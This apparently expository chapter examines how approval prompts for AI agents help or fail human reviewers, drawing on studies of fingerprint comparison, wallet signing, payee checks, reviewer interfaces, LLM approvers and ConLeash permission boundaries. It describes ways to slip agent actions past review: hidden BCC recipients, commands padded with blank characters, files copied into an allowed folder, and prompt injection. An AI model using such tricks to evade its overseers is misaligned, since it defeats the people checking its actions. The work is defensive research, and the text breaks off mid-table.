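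Whether people can judge a value depends partly on what they know. An engineer may understand a shell command that a bookkeeper doesn't. A designer can also make a value easier to judge, for instance by displaying the invoice next to the account number so people can compare the two.

Familiar values are the quickest to judge, but people can be confidently wrong about them. *Real humans, simulated attacks* (Cranor, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers sent shoppers a fake email about their Amazon order. One participant called the web address, amazonaccounts.net, "a genuine address". That person had read the exact value and thought about it, but didn't know that anyone can register a domain name containing "amazon".

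### Comparing long strings

The best evidence on values that people can check comes from encrypted messaging. Each user has a public key, and an attacker who substitutes his own key can read the messages. To detect this, two people can compare key fingerprints, short strings that software computes from the keys. An attacker can't normally produce an identical fingerprint, but he can try many keys until one produces a fingerprint that looks similar.

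Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, tested how well people spot these near-matches. They showed 1,047 people recruited online a business card next to a phone, each with a key fingerprint on it. Participants judged 40 pairs in four formats. Four pairs were near-matches. These agreed at the beginning and end, where people tend to look, but differed in about 29% of the underlying data.

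| Format | Near-matches missed | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal (digits and the letters A to F) | 10.4% | 11.2 seconds |
| Unrelated words, PGP list | 8.8% | 13.0 seconds |
| Base32 (letters and digits) | 8.5% | 10.2 seconds |
| Digits only | 6.3% | 10.6 seconds |
| Unrelated words, Peerio list | 5.8% | 8.7 seconds |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 seconds |

The sentences were grammatical but meaningless, such as one about a "lazy snow", yet they cut misses by about 70% compared with hexadecimal. Participants still tended to think the harder-to-compare hexadecimal and Base32 strings were more secure. Nobody detected a near-match in under 4 seconds, so someone who dismisses a prompt in two seconds has almost certainly not compared a string like this.

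People miss many more fakes when the strings are longer or the fakes look more like the real value. Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023), in *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, had 162 people compare numbers written in groups of five digits. In the near-matches, only one group differed, just past the middle. People accepted 13.2% of these fakes at 20 digits, 30.9% at 40 digits and 43.5% at 60 digits, the length that WhatsApp and Signal use. At 60 digits, 31% of participants missed all four fakes they saw.

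Participants rarely rejected a matching pair (at most 2.7% of the time), but matching pairs took them the longest. People apparently stop as soon as they find a difference, so they read the whole string only when the two match. An approval prompt with a long account number therefore takes the most time to check when the agent has the number right, which is the usual case.

In *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* (Tan, Bauer and colleagues, 2017), 661 participants compared fingerprints as part of another job, which is closer to how people encounter approval prompts. They played an accountant updating employees' social security numbers and had to check a fingerprint for each of 30 employees. One of the 30 was an attack. Attackers succeeded 6% of the time in the best configuration and 72% in the worst. With 48-digit numbers, people missed 35% of attacks.

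Tan and colleagues tested five text formats and three kinds of picture for showing fingerprints. The text formats had similar miss rates, according to Cranor, who worked on the study. People compared pictures faster, but they missed the most attacks when the fingerprint was a cartoon unicorn. They also made more mistakes when picking the matching fingerprint from several than when judging whether a single pair matched.

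Turner and colleagues suggest that Dechand's participants missed so few fakes because they were unusually attentive. The fakes were also easier to spot because more of each string differed, and they were more common, at one pair in 10 compared with one in 30 in Tan's study. In a pilot, Dechand and colleagues found that people who saw attacks more often became better at detecting them.

All three experiments gave people a trusted copy and told them to compare. An approval prompt usually shows the account number alone and leaves the user to find the invoice, so people will probably miss more mismatches. Even getting a trusted copy can be difficult. *Performance and Usability of Visual and Verbal Fingerprints* (2021) cites a study in which 21 of 28 computer science students failed to verify a contact's key in Signal.

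Suppose people make the comparison for half of their prompts, as in the earlier invented example, and then do as well as Turner's participants did at 60 digits. The catch rate would be 1 × 0.5 × 0.565, or about 0.28.

If the trusted copy is already on a computer, software rather than a person should compare the strings, because it can do so perfectly. A payment client could show "This account number differs from the one you paid in June", and the bookkeeper would only have to decide whether the supplier had really changed banks. She may already know, or she can phone to find out.

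### Shortened addresses

Cryptocurrency wallets often shorten an address to its first and last few characters, for example `0x7a3F…91Cd`. That makes it easier to read, but also easier to fake. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes a scam called address poisoning, in which attackers generate addresses and watch for payments involving an address that begins and ends like one of theirs. They then send a transaction from the look-alike to someone involved in the payment, transferring nothing, a tiny amount or a fake token. The look-alike then appears in the victim's transaction history, where the victim may copy it for the next payment.

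An agent told to "pay the same supplier again" could make this mistake too. If its approval prompt showed only `0x7a3F…91Cd`, the prompt would read the same for the supplier and the thief. The identical-prompt proof would then apply, even though the prompt seemed to name an exact recipient.

Creating an address that matches another at both ends isn't difficult. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, writes its addresses as "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal characters. Matching the first four and last four of these takes about 16⁸, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average, ignoring capital letters. A computer can make that many attempts, but not the roughly 10⁴⁸ needed to match all 40.

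Showing the full address makes the two prompts different again, but the difference is in the middle of a long string, where Turner's participants often missed differences. A label such as "You have never paid this address" would be easier to judge. The software would have to base the label on payments the user has made, not on every address in the history, because the attacker can add to the history.

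Malware can also replace a copied cryptocurrency address before the user pastes it. Conference slides published by USENIX (2020) propose picture fingerprints as a defence against this and other attacks, and report that people compare them in about 3 seconds. The unicorn results are a reason to test such pictures against deliberate look-alikes before relying on them.

### Blind signing and clear signing

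A cryptocurrency wallet signs transactions with the owner's secret key. A simple payment has a recipient and an amount, but many transactions run a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. For these, the wallet may show only the program's address, a code for the function to run and a block of hexadecimal. Approving this without understanding it is called blind signing. In clear signing, the wallet decodes the data and shows what the transaction will do.

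The raw data in a request for permission to spend a token, a unit of value that a smart contract tracks, contains the address of the program that wants to spend it and a number for the limit. If that number is the largest the field can hold, the program can take all of the owner's tokens of that kind, now or later. The raw view might show this limit as a row of f's, while a decoded view would say "unlimited".

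To decode a transaction into readable text, a wallet can use rules its makers wrote for common transactions, or a published description of the contract's functions, which often comes from the contract's own developer. A dishonest developer could give a harmful function a reassuring name. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) notes that a readable message such as "verify your account to continue" can also conceal a request for authorisation.

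In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transaction whose real effect they could not see. Requiring several signatures is a good defence against one careless or dishonest employee, but it helps much less when none of the signers can tell what the transaction does.

Qin and Duan surveyed 50 ordinary wallet users, of whom 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient's address, but few look at technical fields such as the expiry time. In a second study, 30 users looked at simulated wallet screens. Thirteen would have signed a normal spending request, and thirteen would have signed a request from a suspicious contract, even though the screens were different.

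Their main experiment compared a standard wallet screen with one that added a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. These are the shares of participants who signed each request:

| Request | Risk | Standard screen | With explanation and risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
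| Swap or transfer tokens between systems | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The explanation and label made people sign fewer dangerous requests and more safe ones. That is better than making people generally suspicious, which would have reduced both. With the standard screen, about four in ten people refused a harmless login, presumably because they couldn't tell it was harmless. The results for medium-risk requests are harder to interpret because it isn't obvious whether someone should sign them.

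Some of the improvement probably came from the coloured labels. In Qin and Duan's analysis of written comments, 48 of the 64 people they list for the new screen mentioned the labels, and only 12 mentioned the explanations. Someone can refuse a transaction because its label is red without understanding the transaction. The same doubt applies to the Verifiable Action Card's results.

Qin and Duan's numbers are also inconsistent. They report 64 people in each group, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51. Their headline accuracy figures, 67.9% for the standard screen and 84.2% for the new one, don't match the task results, however one scores the medium-risk requests. Still, the drop for unlimited spending, from about 19 people in 52 to 5 in 51, is large enough to take seriously.

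### Adding a verified name

A bank account number means little to most payers, but the bank that holds the account knows who owns it. Confirmation of Payee in the United Kingdom and Verification of Payee in the European Union rely on this.

1. The payer enters the recipient's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the two belong together.
3. Before authorising the payment, the payer sees whether the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that the check was unavailable.

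The largest British banks introduced the check in 2020. Banks and other payment providers in the euro area have had to offer it free of charge since October 2025. A mismatch normally triggers a warning, but the payer can still go ahead.

The check lets the bookkeeper judge a name instead of comparing long numbers. If her agent gets a digit wrong, the payment will probably fail the check or go to an account under another name. If a fraudster has altered the account number on a genuine Harlow Audit invoice, the check will show her that the account doesn't belong to Harlow Audit. Even a perfect comparison of the invoice with the pending payment would miss this fraud, because the account numbers would match.

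The check can't show whether she should be paying Harlow Audit. If the firm has changed auditors, last year's auditor will still pass the check, because the name and account match. It also can't detect a wrong amount, or a scam in which the criminal persuades her to pay an account under its real owner's name.

Another difficulty is that the agent may fill in both the name and the account number. Suppose a forged invoice names "Harlow Audit Services" and gives the number of an account the fraudster opened under that name. If the agent copies both, the name will match the account. Like a typed amount, the name needs to come from somewhere other than the agent, such as the bookkeeper's instruction or her firm's records.

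Legitimate payments can also trigger a warning. For example, the bookkeeper will get one if Harlow Audit is a trading name and its account is under "Reyes and Partners".

### Who translates the value

A payee's name, a decoded transaction and a summary of a shell command all translate a raw value into a form easier to judge, but the user then depends on whoever or whatever translated it. This complicates the principle of "what you see is what you sign", because the words on the screen deliberately differ from the data being approved.

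A translation from trusted software is still much better than the agent's paraphrase, but the software may have an outdated record, mistranslate an unusual command or be controlled by an attacker. One of Qin and Duan's participants worried that "if it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation".

Whether that is true depends on how often the translation is wrong and who chooses the cases. Let *t* be the chance that the translation reveals the problem when a value is wrong, and *r* the chance that a reader then recognises it. The recognition term becomes *t* × *r*. If *t* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.8 (both invented), people recognise 76% of the wrong values they read. If they would recognise only 10% from the raw data, the translation is a large improvement.

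An attacker can do better than the average, though, if he finds a request that the software always misdescribes. For that request, *t* is 0 and the translation catches nothing, while the raw value would still have given an expert some chance. So the participant's worry is justified for targeted attacks, but probably not for an agent's ordinary mistakes.

Shell commands show how easily a translation can go wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to clear out some old PDFs, and it writes this:

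```
find ~/invoices -delete -name "*.pdf"
```

The command deletes each file before checking whether its name ends in ".pdf", so it removes everything in the folder. Putting `-delete` at the end would have limited the deletion to PDFs. A translator that doesn't account for word order could describe both versions as "Delete the PDFs in the invoices folder".

The table compares the possible displays for this command and for a payment to Harlow Audit, using an invented account number.

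| Display | Payment recipient | Shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | `XX12 0000 5530 9021 4471`. Exact, but the bookkeeper needs another copy to judge it. | The command above. Exact, but she would have to know how `find` works. |
| Translation | "Harlow Audit, name matches account". Easy to judge, if the name came from a source she trusts. | "Delete the PDFs in the invoices folder". Easy to judge, but false. |
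| Both | She can judge the name and let software compare the number with earlier payments. | An expert might notice the mistake. She probably wouldn't. |

For the payment, showing both the name and the number is the best default, because people can catch different errors with each and neither takes up much room. For the command, the benefit of showing both versions depends on the reader. A programmer can get the general idea from the translation and then check the details in the command itself, but may stop at the translation if it sounds right. The bookkeeper gains almost nothing from seeing the command.

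A plain description of the command's effect would help her more. Software could do a trial run, as EffectGuard does, and show "Permanently delete 412 files, including 96 that are not PDFs" (these numbers are also invented). She doesn't need to understand `find` to see that this isn't what she asked for.

Many commands don't allow a trial run, and the software should then show that the effect is unknown, as Weng's prototype does by marking a command "uninspectable". That label gives the bookkeeper a reason to refuse the command or ask someone who can judge it, though it doesn't help her judge it herself.

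## Experiments that compare the two forms

Researchers can test whether exact values help by giving different people the same requests in different forms and counting what they approve. Hossain and colleagues did this with people reviewing an agent's actions, and Kodathala and colleagues did it with language models. More than a decade earlier, researchers tried something similar with the permission dialogs of phone apps and Facebook logins.

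### Four displays of the same requests

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about requests that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, and had up to 12 steps. Each session lasted about 20 minutes.

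Each interface built on the one before it:

1. The short description says briefly what the agent wants to do, like a conventional approval prompt.
2. The exact-arguments interface adds the arguments of the pending tool call.
3. The event log adds the user's original authorisation and a list of everything the agent has done, in order of time.
4. The consequence summary presents the same facts as the event log, but arranges them around one statement of what the pending action would bring about, given the earlier steps.

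The volunteers also answered comprehension questions and reported how confident they were in their answers. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between a volunteer's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and always reporting 50% confidence would give 0.25. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task.

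| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Correct decisions | Comprehension | Median time | Workload | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 68.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 0.210 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 73.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 0.187 |
| Event log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 77.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 0.164 |
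| Consequence summary | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 80.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 0.143 |

### What the exact arguments added

When the prompt showed the exact arguments instead of asking for general permission, people approved 14 fewer unsafe requests out of 120 and understood more of what was happening. They took about 7 seconds longer per decision.

The sample is small enough that the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Treating every decision as independent, a 95% interval for the difference is:

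0.117 ± 1.96 × √(0.550 × 0.450 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) = 0.117 ± 0.126

The interval runs from about −1 to 24 percentage points, so showing the exact arguments might prevent almost a quarter of unsafe requests from getting through, or might have no effect.

The decisions weren't independent, because each volunteer made six of the 120 decisions in her group, and a trusting person will tend to approve more of her six than a suspicious one. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With *m* = 6 and an invented ρ of 0.1, the interval widens to about −4 to 27 points.

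The true correction may be smaller. Hossain and colleagues report a modelled interval only for the comparison between the event log and the consequence summary. That interval, which accounts for differences between participants and between scenarios, is 23.5 points wide. The simple formula above gives 22.7 points, so clustering seems to have had little effect on that comparison.

The evidence is firmer for showing the exact arguments together with the user's authorisation and the event log. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 32.5% with the event log, and the simple interval for that difference is about 10 to 35 points. So people refuse more bad requests when they see more of the relevant facts, though it's hard to say how much the arguments contribute alone.

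### Better judgement or more caution

Fewer unsafe approvals could simply mean that people refused more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, has a measure called sensitivity that helps separate the two explanations:

d′ = z(share of harmless requests approved) − z(share of unsafe requests approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who approves harmless and unsafe requests equally often has a d′ of 0, however cautious they are. Someone who approves 84% of harmless requests and 16% of unsafe ones has a d′ of about 2. For the exact arguments, d′ = z(0.900) − z(0.433) = 1.28 + 0.17 = 1.45.

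The "caution only" column below shows how many harmless requests people would have approved if their d′ had stayed at 1.26 and they had become just cautious enough to reduce unsafe approvals to the level in the study.

| Interface | d′ | Harmless approvals, caution only | Harmless approvals, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 110 | 110 |
| Exact arguments | 1.45 | 103 | 108 |
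| Event log | 1.60 | 95 | 105 |
| Consequence summary | 1.77 | 85 | 103 |

People became more cautious, since they approved slightly fewer harmless requests with each interface. But caution alone would have reduced those approvals much more, so people also seem to have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

These figures pool everyone's decisions and are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for the rise from 1.26 to 1.45 runs from −0.36 to 0.74. The interval for the whole rise of 0.52, from the short description to the consequence summary, just reaches zero, even before any correction for clustering. The most encouraging result is that d′, comprehension and the Brier score all improved at every step.

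Whether the improvement is worth the time depends on how often requests are unsafe. Suppose the rates in the study held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe. People shown the short description would stop 4.5 of the 10 and refuse about 83 harmless requests, while people shown the exact arguments would stop 5.7 and refuse 99. Stopping the extra 1.2 unsafe requests would take about two more hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments, but it probably isn't for changes to a draft document.

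### Why the true benefit could be larger or smaller

The short description wasn't a pure category-level prompt. By the identical-prompt proof, people who had only identical prompts would have approved harmless and unsafe requests at the same rate. They approved 91.7% of harmless requests and 55.0% of unsafe ones, so they must have got some useful information from either the descriptions or the scenarios. A prompt with only the words "Allow this action?" would probably do worse than the short description. If so, replacing it with exact arguments would help by more than 11.7 points.

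The volunteers also judged scenarios that somebody else had written, and neither the short description nor the exact-arguments interface repeated what the user had authorised. The bookkeeper gave her agent its instructions herself, so if she remembers them, exact values should be more useful to her than they were to the volunteers. The event log both restated the user's restrictions and added the agent's history, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

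A third reason is the choice of violations. For the event log and the consequence summary, 80 of the 120 unsafe decisions concerned cumulative violations, which aren't visible in the call itself, and the other 40 concerned local violations, which are. Hossain and colleagues give this breakdown only for those two interfaces, but the mix was presumably the same for the others.

Suppose the exact arguments helped only with local violations, and people with the short description approved 55% of both types. All 14 extra refusals would then be for the 40 local violations, reducing approvals of those from 22 to 8. A figure of 8 is plausible, since people approved 10 of these violations with the event log and 7 with the consequence summary. The average benefit of 11.7 points would combine a benefit of 35 points for local violations with none for the other type, though the published figures can't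 confirm this.

As in Yan's experiment, unsafe requests were common, reviewing was the only task and nobody had time to get bored, so the volunteers were probably more attentive than people at work. When shown the exact arguments, they spent a median of 23.4 seconds on a prompt, nearly three times as long as Yan's participants. They still approved 43% of the unsafe requests, which is hard to explain as clicking without looking, given how long they took.

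Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, meaning that they didn't publish a plan for it before collecting the data. Without such a plan, researchers can more easily choose the comparison that came out well, even unintentionally. The paper calls its analyses exploratory.

### When every argument looks right

Hossain and colleagues designed their study around cumulative violations, such as the earlier report.csv example, in which an approved auditor received raw invoice rows instead of "summary totals only". A reviewer who correctly checks every argument of that call will still approve it, because the violation lies in the link between the attachment, the rows it came from and the user's restriction.

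The event log contains all three, but they are mixed in with everything else the agent did. When the log has 12 steps, the reviewer has to notice that an entry about selecting rows is relevant to an entry about sending a file, and then remember the restriction.

The consequence summary shows her that connection. It quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the agent's history next to the exact tool, file and recipient. Directly above the buttons, it states that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the pending action would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction. She can open the log entries behind the statement to check it.

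To write such a statement, software has to know where each file came from. It keeps a record of ancestry, called lineage, by a simple rule. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Under this rule, the new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it, so sensitive data stays in the record even when the agent copies it into a file with a harmless name.

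It also catches harmless files, because a file of totals is computed from the same raw rows that a forbidden file copies. The record of what the agent did must therefore show whether it added up the rows or copied them. If the record is vague, the reviewer will read much the same statement for a harmless file and a forbidden one.

### The event log and the consequence summary

The event log and the consequence summary contain the same facts, so any difference in results should come from how those facts are arranged. The first three intervals below are credible intervals, each with a 95% probability of containing the true difference if the researchers' statistical model is right. The interval for time comes from resampling the participants.

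| Measure | Event log | Consequence summary | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 32.5% | 24.2% | −7.9 points | −19.7 to 3.8 |
| Harmless requests approved | 87.5% | 85.8% | −1.7 points | −10.9 to 7.5 |
| Comprehension | 76.7% | 81.7% | +5.1 points | −4.1 to 14.8 |
| Median time | 38.6 s | 33.2 s | −5.4 s | −11.0 to −0.1 |

Only the time saving is distinguishable from zero, and barely. The summary probably reduces unsafe approvals somewhat, but Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. They also say they can't rule out that it reduces harmless approvals by more than five points. Both interfaces were much more tiring than the short description, so although the summary saves people from piecing the information together, they still have to read it.

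In the longest workflows, where a log should be hardest to use, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the summary and 20 of 60 with the log. But when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to describe a file that has passed through several others, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. With groups this small, one or two different decisions would change the comparison.

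In the study, the summaries were always correct. A product would have to generate them with software, which Hossain and colleagues tested separately. The software detected 38 of 40 local violations (95%) but only 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86%). When some of the agent's actions were missing from the record, it detected 51 of the 80 cumulative violations (64%).

Reviewers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations (27.5%) with the correct summaries, compared with 36% with the plain event log. If they also approved every violation that the software missed (13.75% of them), which is a pessimistic assumption, the rate with summaries would rise to about 37% (0.8625 × 0.275 + 0.1375 × 1). Summaries that are wrong about one time in seven could therefore lose their whole advantage, depending on how readily people trust them. Hossain and colleagues propose a further study that gives people deliberately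 wrong summaries to see who catches the errors.

The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with malicious content, blocking reduced one agent's unsafe actions from 52 to 6. The number of harmless runs the agent completed also fell, from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest leaving clear cases to the software and asking a person when the record is incomplete, with a prompt that states what is missing.

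### What models catch

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. These models read everything they are given, so the results mostly isolate the effect of the display.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. An attacker controlling the agent added a blind copy to another address, and the agent's description left out the copy but was otherwise accurate. All 15 models approved the request when they had only the description, but refused it when they saw a card generated from the call, because the card listed both recipients.

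This advantage depended on the type of attack. When an attack added a decoy recipient, the models caught none of the cases from the description alone, because it gave no sign of the decoy, but caught all of them with the card. When an attacker used a web address with look-alike characters, the models caught 96% of the attacks from the description alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address in it. A description can therefore work well if it happens to contain the wrong value, but the reviewer can't count on that.

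With the card, the models did worst when the attacker replaced a value with another plausible one, though they still caught 88% of these attacks. An agent that confuses two auditors also produces a plausible wrong value.

Copying the agent's call to the screen isn't always enough for a person to judge it. In one attack, the agent put 3,000 blank characters in front of a dangerous command, so a person reading the prompt on a phone might see only empty space. The approval card replaced the blanks with a marker giving their number and flagged the command behind them, which made the prompt slightly less literal than the raw text but much easier to judge.

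Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether the agent's explanation does harm when it appears beside the exact values. They simulated an approver who believes the agent's text whenever it is on the screen. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time, both with the description alone and with the card and explanation together. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. With real language models as approvers, removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Whether people behave more like the simulated approver or the language models is an open question, and the answer matters for products that put a readable summary above the raw command.

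Across all the attacks, models shown the card caught 98%, while volunteers shown the exact arguments refused 57% of unsafe requests. The 41-point gap doesn't measure reviewing ability alone, because the models had an easier task. They could compare each card with the user's request, and most of the attacks were visible in the call. The volunteers' screen didn't show what the user had authorised, and probably two-thirds of their unsafe requests looked fine.

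### Showing people their own photos and contacts

Before AI agents, the closest experiments compared broad permissions with concrete examples of what they cover. *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures* (Harbach, 2014) describes two experiments that Harbach ran with three colleagues on the list of permissions that Android then showed before installing an app.

Harbach kept the layout of this dialog but filled it with data from the user's phone. If an app requested access to stored files, the dialog showed the user's photos one after another, with a warning that the app could delete them. For the contacts permission, it showed three real contacts, and for the location permission, a satellite picture of where the user was. The software picked the examples at random so that the dialog would look different each time.

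In the laboratory, 36 people used their own phones to choose apps for six purposes from a copy of Google's app store. For each purpose, they could pick an app that asked for few permissions, a similar one that asked for more, or neither. Half saw the standard dialog and half saw the examples. Another 332 people did the same task online for an imaginary friend, whose photos and contacts the researchers had made up.

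These are averages over the six choices, calculated from Harbach's results:

| Choice | Laboratory, standard | Laboratory, examples | Online, standard | Online, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App with more permissions | 39.8% | 26.9% | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| App with fewer permissions | 56.5% | 46.3% | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Neither | 3.7% | 26.9% | 7.4% | 21.2% |

In the online experiment, the examples made the more demanding apps less popular but didn't affect the popularity of the others, so people seemed to be distinguishing better between the two kinds. In the laboratory, both kinds became less popular, which looks more like general alarm.

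The individual choices are just as mixed. Tetrity, an app that asked for no permissions, rose from 49% to 68% online. But a note-taking app that asked for only two fell from 79% to 58%, while its rival, which asked for eight, stayed at 13%. Several people in that comparison seem to have decided against getting a note-taking app.

None of the apps was known to be malicious, so no choice was a mistake in the way that approving an email to a stranger is. Besides the examples, the new dialog had slightly larger headings and new wording that described possible harms, such as an app downloading malware. The network access permission had this wording but no examples. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures and names.

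In the laboratory, the median time people spent on the dialog rose from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds with the new version. That is enough time to recognise a photo of one's family but wouldn't be enough to compare an account number.

### Why Facebook users ignored theirs

A similar idea had made no visible difference a year earlier, in a laboratory experiment on Facebook Connect, which lets people log in to other websites with their Facebook account in exchange for some of their profile data. In *My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!*, Egelman (2013) varied how trustworthy the website was, how much information it requested and how the consent dialog was laid out. According to Harbach, some dialogs displayed the actual profile data the website would receive, such as the person's name, gender or relationship status.

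None of these changes had an observable effect. Egelman thinks people probably didn't read the dialogs, because they already knew them from other websites. Yet 88% broadly understood what data a website would collect, and 15% refused to use Facebook Connect, citing privacy. Participants seem to have decided once whether to log in with Facebook and then applied that decision to every website, without looking at what data each one requested. A category-level prompt invites the same kind of general decision, but here people made it even though the dialog showed the specific data.

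Harbach attributes the difference to the kind of data involved. He argues that people had already given their profile to at least one online service, and that a name or a gender is too concrete for an example to clarify, whereas many of his own participants hadn't realised that an app could read or delete so much. This explanation seems right, though incomplete. The online participants reacted to an imaginary man's photos, so the data had to be informative but didn't have to be their own.

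Novelty may explain as much of the difference. Egelman's participants had already seen the Facebook dialog many times, while Harbach's saw a new dialog at most a few times in one session. An approval prompt that shows the recipient of every email would be new to users in its first week, like Harbach's dialog, but by the end of the year it would be as familiar as Facebook's.

What people lost by refusing also differed. In Harbach's experiments, someone who turned down an app could choose a similar one or nothing, and no app was actually installed. Someone who refused Facebook Connect gave up an easier way to log in. The bookkeeper is closer to the Facebook user, because if she refuses the agent's email, she still has to send one herself.

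The Facebook dialogs are the closer match to a literal-value prompt because they showed the actual values the website would receive. Harbach's examples only illustrated what a permission covered. Three contacts on the screen show that an app can read the address book, but not whose details it will read or what it will do with them. A similar prompt for the bookkeeper would show a few names from her address book beside the "Always allow email" button, to remind her who else the agent could then write to.

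## Approving a bounded range instead of every value

The "Always allow email" button could include limits. For example, the bookkeeper's client could instead offer "Always allow email to d.reyes@harlow-audit.example with files from `audit/q3`". She would be approving a whole category of emails at once, but she could still read and judge the exact recipient and folder.

A bounded approval lets the agent send the files in one folder to one person, and the client has to prompt the user again for anything else. If a prompt injection causes the agent to try to send invoice records to an outside address, "Always allow email" lets the email go out, while the bounded approval triggers a prompt.

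The bounded permission still lets the agent choose details such as which file in the folder to send, the text of the message and the number of emails, and a mistake in any of these goes through without a prompt. The folder limit also offers less protection if the agent can write to `audit/q3`, because it could copy the full ledger there and then email it within the limits. The bookkeeper should still consider whether she would accept the worst action the permission covers, though exact limits make that action easier to identify.

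### How ConLeash draws a boundary

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li and colleagues describe ConLeash, software that sits between an agent and its tools and works out such limits from the calls the agent makes. It reduces each call to a boundary with four parts:

1. **Source:** where the data comes from.
2. **Destination:** where the data goes.
3. **Sensitivity:** whether the data is sensitive.
4. **Effect:** what the call does, such as read, write, delete or run a program.

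Sources and destinations fall into a few classes. The file classes, from narrowest to widest, are one exact file, its parent folder and the whole computer. The network classes are the internal network and the wider public internet. The agent's own working memory is a separate class.

A permission has the same four parts, so software can compare it with a new call. If φ is the boundary of the call and φ′ is the boundary the user has allowed, then:

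φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if source ⊑ source′, destination ⊑ destination′, sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effect ⊑ effect′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no wider than". All four parts have to fit, so permission to read every file on the computer doesn't include permission to delete one of them.

Two different folders may both be classed as a "parent folder", so ConLeash can also require the real path to match a pattern, such as `audit/q3/*`.

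ConLeash prompts the user when no rule covers a call, or when the narrowest rules that cover it disagree. The prompt offers options of different scope, such as this file, this folder, or this folder and everything below it. The user's choice becomes a rule for later calls.

Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". A language model translates the sentence into a formal rule, and ConLeash then blocks any call that breaks it, without asking and regardless of what else the user has allowed.

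### One folder and five later calls

Suppose the agent wants to read `invoices/q3/0417.pdf`, and the bookkeeper chooses "Always allow reading files in this folder". The permission now has these parts:

- Source: the folder, with the pattern `invoices/q3/*`
- Destination: the agent's working memory
- Sensitivity: not sensitive
- Effect: read

Five later calls would come out like this:

| Later call | Part that doesn't fit | Result |
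|---|---|---|
| Read `invoices/q3/0418.pdf` | None | Runs without a prompt |
| Delete `invoices/q3/0417.pdf` | Effect | ConLeash asks |
| Read `invoices/q2/0311.pdf` | Source (the path pattern) | ConLeash asks |
| Read `invoices/q3/bank-login.txt`, which she has marked as sensitive | Sensitivity | ConLeash asks |
| Upload `invoices/q3/0418.pdf` to a website | Destination and effect | ConLeash asks |

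When the agent asks for the second-quarter invoice, she might allow it to read everything under `invoices`. That is sensible, but a series of such approvals could gradually add up to the general permission she was trying to avoid.

The sensitivity label follows the data, like the lineage record described earlier. If the agent compresses `bank-login.txt` into an archive and tries to email it, ConLeash treats the archive as sensitive too. This catches some cumulative violations, but not those involving unlabelled data, such as ordinary invoice rows copied into `report.csv`.

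The comparison follows fixed rules, but a language model assigns the labels it uses. A label that is too strict causes an unnecessary prompt, and one that is too loose can let an action outside the limits run. Labelling took 4.69 seconds per call, while the comparison took about 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect to avoid most of the delay by preparing and storing labels in advance.

In the ConLeash paper's first test, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps across 984 partly artificial sequences of calls. However, the right decisions came from simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the result mainly shows that the model labels calls consistently. It is little evidence of whether users would draw the same boundaries.

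### Replaying 50 real sessions

For a second test, six developers at two companies supplied 50 sessions of real work with a coding agent, containing 1,435 tool calls. Li and colleagues identified 291 calls that crossed a boundary, then replayed the sessions under different kinds of permission.

| Permission | Crossings caught | Share |
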